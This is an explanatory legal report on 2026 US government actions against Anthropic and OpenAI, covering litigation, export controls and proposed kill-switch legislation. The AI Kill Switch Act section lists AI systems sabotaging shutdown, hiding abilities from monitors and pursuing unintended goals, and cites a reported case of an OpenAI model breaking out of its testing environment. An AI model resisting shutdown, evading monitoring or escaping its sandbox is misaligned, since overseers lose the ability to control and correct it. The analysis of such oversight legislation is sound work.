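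More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. Many defence contractors looked into ending their reliance on Claude. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the military.

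Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It expected to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Trade associations told Lin that the consequences for their members had included "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen".

The government kept dealing with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement on a contract. In April senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

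### The retaliation claim

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March, and Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She wrote that the ban appeared "designed to punish" the company (Tillman, 2026, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*). The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay. On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, finding that no dispute over the important facts required a trial.

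The Ninth Circuit's test for retaliation has three parts:

1. The plaintiff engaged in activity that the Constitution protects.
2. The government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a substantial motive for the response.

If the plaintiff shows all three, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. Showing that it could lawfully have done so is not enough.

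On the first part, the government argued that Anthropic had only negotiated a contract and that this was not speech. Lin answered that Amodei had spoken on a matter of great public concern, the military's use of AI. She cited *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the idea that pressure on business relationships is unrelated to speech. The government did not dispute the second part.

The third was harder because Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised the Pentagon at the same time. The government said it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without criticising it. Hegseth's ultimatum partly supports this argument, since he tied the designation to the contract term and made the threat two days before Amodei's announcement.

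But Amodei had been speaking publicly for weeks by then, and Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute became public. The punishments came the day after his announcement. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and according to the memo, the company's conduct in the press had increased the risk. *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) treated the case as a warning to officials who berate companies on social media. Much of the plaintiff's evidence came from officials' own posts, as in Attorney General Bondi's case.

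Lin's argument that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms is less convincing. She inferred this from the government's statement that it feared secret sabotage whatever the contract allowed, but Hegseth had told the company on 24 February that it could avoid punishment by accepting. The breadth of the measures is better evidence of retaliation. A dispute over two contract terms could explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why officials also went after Anthropic's unrelated business.

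The government also asked for a more lenient test, the *Pickering* framework. When the government responds to the speech of its own employees or contractors, this framework weighs their rights against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that it did not apply because officials had gone far beyond ending a contract, but added that Anthropic would have won under it too. If the Pentagon had only cancelled its agreement with Anthropic, the framework would probably have applied, and Anthropic would have had a harder case.

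At the July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, which Parloff (2026) live-blogged, Lin raised a simpler example, asking whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Lin wrote that settled law already forbade ending a contract for that reason.

### How this differs from coercing an intermediary

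Officials had punished Anthropic directly and in writing, and their orders stopped it from competing for federal work regardless of what Amazon or Microsoft decided. So Anthropic did not have to prove that any cloud provider had felt threatened or acted on a threat. The NRA, by contrast, had to allege threats to its insurers, and the *Murthy* plaintiffs failed because they could not link the platforms' decisions to particular officials.

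However, a retaliation claim depends heavily on motive. A developer that had never said anything controversial would struggle to show that officials were punishing its speech. Even an outspoken developer would lose if the government proved it would have acted anyway, for example because of a real security flaw.

Hegseth's sentence could also have supported a coercion claim, because it put pressure on Anthropic's suppliers. If a supplier had dropped Anthropic because of the post, the connection would have been easy to show. But if Hegseth had phoned the cloud providers privately, and one had then suspended Anthropic for breaching the provider's acceptable-use policy, Anthropic would have known only about the breach. It would have needed evidence of the call to make either claim against him.

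### Notice, statutory power and the claims Anthropic lost

Lin also ruled that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Damage to a company's reputation can support such a claim only if the company also loses a legal right. Anthropic had lost the right to be considered for government work while officials publicly called it a danger to the country. Unless there was a real emergency, it was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the government acted.

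With advance notice, Anthropic could have responded to the main risk in Michael's memo by explaining that it had no access to deployed models. It learned the factual basis for its designation only after it had sued.

The next claims came under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency actions that exceed the agency's powers or lack a reasoned basis. The government tried to keep the ban on commercial activity out of court by arguing that Hegseth could not have meant it literally, since he had no authority to issue it. Lin rejected this argument because Hegseth had issued the post as head of the department, made it effective immediately and called it final. She reasoned that if an agency could escape review by pointing out that its own order was unlawful, courts could never review the clearest abuses.

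On the merits, the government no longer defended the ban. Section 3252 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, but it does not let him control what contractors do elsewhere. Lin called the ban a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on third parties to stop dealing with the real target.

She set aside the formal designation too, for several reasons:

- **Definition:** The statute concerns an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a system, for example by adding a malicious "unwanted function". Lin read this as covering secret attacks, and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Lawfare traced the law to a foreign intelligence operation that put malware on classified networks through a USB drive.
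- **Alternatives:** The Secretary must determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and discuss them in notices to Congress. Hegseth asserted the conclusion, but his six identical notices discussed no alternatives.
- **Risk assessment:** Pentagon rules assign this to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.
- **Pretext:** Michael wrote the memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, and his optimistic email to Amodei two days later contradicted it.

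Section 3252 also restricts court review when the government limits disclosure of a designation. Lawfare argued that Anthropic could get around this restriction in several ways. In the end, the government filed its entire record on the public docket. If a designation rested on secret evidence, the company could have a harder time getting a judge to review it.

Anthropic's last claim relied on a law that bars agencies from issuing unauthorised orders. Anthropic won that claim against the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and Homeland Security. It lost the claim against five more, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, because the record showed only interim steps. It lost every claim against four bodies that had not taken part, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration.

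Anthropic's only claim to fail completely was that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. Anthropic had mentioned some procurement statutes and Congress's control of spending only in passing, and Lin found this insufficient to show that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority. This made little practical difference, because she had already found that agencies violated the First Amendment by carrying out the order. Trump was not a defendant, so the relief applied only to the agencies. Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and refused to delay it by a week.

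### The D.C. Circuit's contrary ruling

Hegseth had excluded Claude under a second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged that decision directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness".

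The same judges ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a risk covered by the statute, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He found that Hegseth had stayed within the limits of the Act and the Constitution. Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

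The court also rejected the First Amendment claim. The headline of Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms rather than to its speech. Lin reached the opposite conclusion about motive. The refusal is a more plausible motive for excluding Claude from military systems, which at least relates to the disputed terms, than for banning all commerce with Anthropic.

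In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggested that lawmakers had different threats in mind. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and let him skip the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

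In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit had put the government's appeal from Lin's preliminary injunction on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

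### What the government may still do

Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to buy AI from any company. It may end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and require new ones to allow "all lawful uses". Ordinary procurement rules also let agencies suspend or debar a supplier after giving it a chance to respond. The Pentagon could even use § 3252 against an AI company if it had evidence of a covert threat and followed the required steps.

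The D.C. Circuit's decision goes further and lets the Pentagon use the 2018 Act to keep Claude out of its supply chain, including systems that contractors run for it. It does not revive Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. Contractors may still find it simpler to avoid Anthropic altogether than to separate their military work from everything else. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

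## June 2026: Anthropic's models withdrawn and OpenAI's release held back

On Friday 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, the Commerce Department ordered it to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic saw no other way to comply than to disable both models for everyone, and access did not return until 1 July. In the meantime, White House officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed without being ordered to.

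In both cases officials dealt with the developer, not its cloud providers. But the first case began when Amazon, a cloud provider, told the government about a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of powerful models before release. The order explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

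Amazon researchers found the weakness while testing Fable 5, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the weakness during a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. This part of the account comes from two people familiar with Amazon, who had reason to describe the calls favourably.

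On Friday the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the weakness or withdraw the models. A person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that officials had given no earlier sign that they considered Fable 5 a threat to national security, and that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. A US official told Axios, in *How the world's top AI models were revived*, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Trump's instructions, told him to resolve the problem fast, and warned that a letter imposing export controls was on its way.

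The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Herrera and Nolan place the 90-minute deadline before the letter, while the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter. Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline and phoned Lutnick back that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, the US official told Axios. Both models were offline by 10 pm.

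The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, wrote on X that Saturday that Amodei would neither fix the flaw nor pull the model, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. The person familiar with Anthropic said the company had argued that the flaw was minor and that other public models had the same capabilities. Both could be describing the same phone calls, since officials in a hurry might have taken an argument about how serious the flaw was as a refusal to fix it.

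Anthropic then needed more than two weeks to satisfy the government's testers. It could hardly have done so in 90 minutes, so in practice the demand to fix or withdraw the models required Anthropic to withdraw them.

Officials may have had other reasons to act. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more after the administration approved the list. Several weeks before the letter, officials had informally asked Anthropic to cut off one Mythos user, a telecommunications company, and a person close to Anthropic said it did so quickly.

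### Eighteen days offline

| June and July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 14 June | More than 120 security and technology professionals ask the government to lift the controls |
| Monday 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| Tuesday 16 June | Bloomberg publishes Lutnick's letter, and the talks reach an impasse |
| Thursday 18 June | Four members of Congress ask Lutnick for his legal basis |
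| Tuesday 23 June | A customer of Anthropic sues the government |
| Friday 26 June | Lutnick clears Mythos 5 for selected users, and OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 |
| Tuesday 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| Wednesday 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

In their open letter, covered in PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*, the professionals also asked for a new process for assessing AI risks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models while evaluating them. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, took the episode as a warning against relying on a single supplier.

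Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and tried to show that it had already solved the problem. The US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, said Anthropic's changes were not good enough. Anthropic made more changes, and the agencies approved them one by one. The company says the new safeguards stop the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

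Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that in a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 US institutions use it. The letter did not mention Fable 5. The Commerce Department could list the users of Mythos 5 in an annex, which it could not do for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

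Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Anthropic publicly promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, quick notice of serious weaknesses, dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued existing work, but no statute required any of it, and Anthropic made the promises while it needed the government's permission to sell its best product. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

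### Why a ban on foreign users shut out everyone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It usually works through published rules, but an is-informed letter takes effect immediately and privately, without a chance for comment beforehand. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national in the world, rather than named counterparties as those letters did.

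Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of either model to any destination or any "'foreign person' wherever located". He gave no reasons and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would last "until further notice". He relied on two provisions:

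- **15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)** lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Anthropic could not comply by blocking internet traffic from abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule does not treat lawful permanent residents as foreign. Anthropic would therefore have had to check whether each user was a citizen or permanent resident, and it had no reliable way to do that in real time. A billing address does not show nationality, and a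 business account may serve employees of many nationalities.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls like these could keep a company from using some of the researchers it needs to fix the problem. Lutnick's second letter, two weeks later, exempted those employees for Mythos 5.

If Lutnick did tell Amodei that the shutdown was the goal, he used a power over exports to cut off domestic users. Americans using the models in the United States were not exporting anything, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign users. A developer that had already verified its customers' nationality could have kept much of its domestic service running, so the identity checks that some researchers want cloud providers to perform might also protect a developer's customers from such an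 order.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud providers control. Users send prompts and receive answers, but never get the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Lutnick's order depended on treating this exchange as an export.

In three earlier advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the opposite view, that export controls did not cover remote use of software in the cloud if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions were still on the bureau's website and that companies have relied on them widely. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access. Congress would have had little reason to consider the bill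 if BIS already had that authority.

The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The government could argue that access to a model's answers gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a competitor collects many of those answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this.

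The essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to its source code. This is a good answer for a user who asks a few questions a day, but less convincing for an organisation that sends millions of prompts to copy the model. BIS could have written a narrower control for that kind of copying.

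Rozenshtein suggested the government could also argue that some of a model's answers are technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Sending such an answer to a foreign user would then be an export. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any kind of answer, or any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

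The provisions he cited are also poorly suited to a worldwide ban. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries. Mayer Brown accepted that public reports about the models' capabilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on that basis. Section 4817 requires an interagency process and public notice before a technology is treated as emerging. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had followed that process for the models. They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether other companies' models had the same capability.

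Anthropic might have qualified for an exemption, because the regulations do not control software that its maker has already distributed widely. Its best argument, however, would have been that nothing was exported because users never receive the model. Claiming the exemption as well would have been awkward, since it applies to software the public already has.

Lawyers disagreed about the order's overall legal strength. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework "facially plausible", more so than the Pentagon's designation. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The government's argument was solid for foreign employees who handle the weights, and perhaps for copies of the weights that a cloud provider might store in a data centre abroad, but weak for the ordinary users who made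 up nearly all of the people affected.

### The customer that sued

Unlike with the Pentagon's ban, Anthropic did not go to court over the letter. It had reason to think negotiating would be faster. Both sides said publicly that they wanted a quick resolution. Anthropic had also recently filed confidentially for an initial public offering, so a long absence of its best models would have been costly.

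One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the United States instead, in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its software developers include Canadians who work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not recover ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

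Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos* (2026). It asked the court to set the order aside. It also asked the court to restore its access while the case continued, according to *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (Mealey's, 2026).

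Legion could trace its loss to an official much more easily than the *Murthy* plaintiffs could. Anthropic disabled the models within hours and said publicly that it was doing so because of the letter. An order against the government would probably also have helped Legion, since Anthropic wanted to restore service. The statute was a bigger obstacle, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which Anthropic had used successfully against the Pentagon. A challenger therefore generally has to show that the department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

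The Commerce Department lifted the controls seven days after Legion sued, apparently before any ruling on them. Legion regained its access, and the government gained a strong argument that the case was moot. Legion could respond that stopping the challenged conduct does not always end a case, especially if the defendant remains free to resume it. But a company that wants to get back to work has little reason to keep paying to argue the point. The dispute over remote access remained unsettled, and BIS could send a similar letter to another developer.

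### Amazon's conflicting roles

When Amazon became the government's informant in June, it was already Anthropic's main cloud provider, a major shareholder and a seller of Claude. It also developed competing models called Nova and had been one of the first companies to receive Mythos for defensive work.

These roles gave Amazon conflicting interests. Trouble at Anthropic could help Amazon's own models, but it would also reduce the value of Amazon's shares in Anthropic and the income from a very large cloud customer. The known facts do not suggest a plan to harm a competitor. Amazon told Anthropic first, Jassy raised the matter during a call about something else, and he spoke of every developer's models. However, Herrera and Nolan say that he almost certainly knew of the tension between Anthropic and the administration, so he could have expected officials to react strongly. Semafor reported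 that other companies had also warned the government.

An Amazon spokesperson said that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that the company does not share details of those discussions. Some Amazon employees joked that the company had "snitched". Amazon then stayed out of the negotiations over access. It did work with Anthropic to review the report, and later helped draft an industry standard for judging such weaknesses.

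Amazon could have withdrawn Fable 5 from its hosted model service after its researchers reported the weakness, or suspended Anthropic's account under its contract, but nobody has reported that it did either. The models disappeared from Amazon's cloud because Anthropic disabled them for all customers, and older Claude models stayed available there. After the controls ended, Anthropic restored access through its own services on 1 July and promised to do the same through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". Customers who bought Fable 5 through a cloud provider may therefore have waited longer than those who bought it directly.

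A provider with this much knowledge of a customer can seriously damage it without interrupting its service. Cloud contracts restrict when a provider may suspend an account, but they do much less to stop it from telling officials about a problem it has found in a product that it also sells. There are good safety reasons not to forbid such disclosures. The customer therefore depends on the provider to describe the problem accurately and on officials to test the claim before they act. The US official who spoke to Axios said the government ran its own tests, but it is unclear how much of that testing it had finished by Friday evening.

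### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government had asked the company to release the model first to a short list of trusted partners. Altman wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

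The request came from the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and its Office of the National Cyber Director. Quartz (2026) reported that they wanted to test the security of new models before wider release. OpenAI planned to give access to 20 partners, some of them through Bedrock, Amazon's hosted model service. So Amazon was helping to distribute OpenAI's model to approved customers while it could not offer them Fable 5.

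OpenAI announced the limited preview on Friday 26 June, the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for selected users. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company was acting at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. This is a milder account than Altman's memo, in which officials approved each customer. OpenAI also objected to the arrangement, writing that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It had agreed because it considered this the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

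OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported that the administration had given permission after further tests and meetings. The review was voluntary, but both sides behaved as if OpenAI needed permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth". He also called the government's technical abilities "impressive".

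No official appears to have threatened OpenAI, and the company may have agreed partly because it shared the security concerns or wanted good relations with the administration. But 12 days before Altman wrote to his staff, Lutnick had taken a competitor's best models off the market on a theory that could apply equally to GPT-5.6, so OpenAI did not need a warning to know what might happen if it refused.

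### A request compared with an order

| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Both models offline less than five hours after the letter | OpenAI limited the release before launch |
| Formal scope | Foreign nationals everywhere | All customers except about 20 partners |
| People affected | Every user of two models already in service | Everyone waiting for a new model |
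| Record | A signed letter that cited two legal provisions | Altman's memo and OpenAI's announcement |
| Stated penalty | Criminal and civil penalties | None reported |
| Court review | Possible, and a customer sued within 11 days | No order for a court to set aside |
| Time to general access | 18 days | 13 days |

The request was broader than the order in one respect, because it also covered sales to American citizens. The letter could not lawfully have stopped OpenAI from making those sales, since a formal order has to fit within a statute. The request could include them because a company can agree to limits that no official has the power to impose.

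The request also did less damage because hardly anyone was using GPT-5.6 yet, whereas Anthropic's customers had built products on Fable 5 and lost it without warning. It is better for everyone if officials raise serious concerns before release. OpenAI had time to make changes and had no service to restore.

The written order left much better evidence. Within a week of Lutnick's letter, lawyers and members of Congress were finding weaknesses in the provisions it cited. Neither White House office is known to have given OpenAI a comparable document. Critics could not tell what standard the officials were applying, which customers they had rejected or what changes they had asked for. A customer whose application failed would not have known whether OpenAI or the government had rejected it.

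Lutnick withdrew his order before a judge could rule on it, so neither company obtained a court decision on what the government may do. Still, a court can review a written order if the government keeps it in force. OpenAI could have refused the request and challenged any order that followed, but it would have risked losing weeks of sales while a competitor was returning to the market.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

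Some members of Congress want a statute written for emergencies like these. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had signed the June letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

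The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing at market prices. It covers any company that operates such a system (or a product containing one), offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Anthropic and OpenAI would qualify. A cloud company that runs and sells someone else's model might also qualify if it earned enough from it. A company that only rents out the machines probably would not, because the developer operates the model.

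The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
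- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The list does not include a reported weakness in a model's safeguards, so the bill would probably not have authorised the June shutdown. The worry then was that people would misuse Fable 5, not that the model would act on its own. The bill also would not have covered the delay of GPT-5.6, which had not yet caused any incident.

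The definition of loss of control, on the other hand, is very broad because it sets no minimum level of harm. An AI agent that pursued the wrong goal while booking a flight could arguably meet it. The main safeguard against overreaction is a requirement that any order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary could suspend one account or limit some uses instead of shutting down the whole system. The exclusion for structured testing may also cause disputes. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that an OpenAI model had broken out of its testing environment a week before the bill's introduction, and lawyers could argue over whether such an incident happened during a test.

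An order under the bill would leave a clearer record than either of the June cases did. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and report to Congress on the incident and the action ordered. The company would have to notify its users as far as practicable and preserve the model's weights so it could restore service later. But the bill sets no deadline for the report and exempts companies' non-public information from freedom-of-information laws.

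The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go directly to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The bill would give the company a faster and more certain path to court than Legion had, but it sets no deadline for the judges and gives customers no right of their own to seek review.

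The text would not make this the only way to stop a model. BIS could still send is-informed letters, and officials could still make requests like the one to OpenAI. A formal power might make those requests more effective, because a company would know that officials could order a shutdown, though only if they could point to a covered incident.

In August, Rep. Ted Lieu's office was still urging Congress to pass the bill in 2026, while the White House was discussing its voluntary review system with AI companies. Like the JAWBONE Act, the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before 3 January 2027.

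## How the legal limits apply to pressure against an AI workload

Anthropic won its retaliation claim in San Francisco without having to prove that Claude's answers are speech, because its chief executive's public statements were clearly speech. Under *Vullo*, pressure on a developer's cloud provider violates the First Amendment only if the official meant to punish or suppress protected speech. A developer that has made no such statements therefore has a harder case, because it must show that the workload itself was speech.

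Courts first ask whether the First Amendment covers an activity, and then whether it protects that activity against a particular restriction. The government can still restrict covered speech if it has a strong enough reason.

### Which AI workloads are speech

#### Training a model

The closest precedents concern ordinary software. In the 1990s two professors challenged export rules that required a licence before they could publish encryption programs. The Ninth Circuit ruled for one of them in *Bernstein* (1999) but later withdrew the opinion. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that code can convey ideas between programmers, but held that a programmer's instructions to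 a computer are never protected.

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause reviewed these cases for the Third Circuit. Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who are not licensed or registered gun manufacturers. Krause rejected the idea that all code is speech and held that First Amendment coverage depends on the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what it communicates. The company lost because its complaint did not explain what its files expressed, and it had declined a chance to amend.

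A training run has a weak claim to protection under this test. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms, which engineers write, discuss and teach. But an official who stops a run only prevents chips from executing the code, and the engineers can still publish it. *Corley* gave no protection to communication between a programmer and a machine.

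The developer's better argument is that its choices are like an editor's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court said that compiling and curating other people's speech is itself expressive. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that an AI company makes the same kind of choice when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and designs its safeguards.

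This argument suits later stages of training better than the early stage that usually takes most of the computing. In that early stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and a developer that collects nearly all the text it can get expresses little by doing so. Later stages shape how the model answers. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, points out that Anthropic's staff write a "constitution" of values and train Claude to follow it, and compares this with the custom wedding websites that the Supreme Court called "pure speech" in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023).

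*303 Creative* was about the government forcing someone to speak, so it would help a developer more against an official who wanted to change a model's values than against one who wanted to switch off the chips. *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic, similarly uses *Moody* to argue that the government cannot force a developer to remove safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper what to print.

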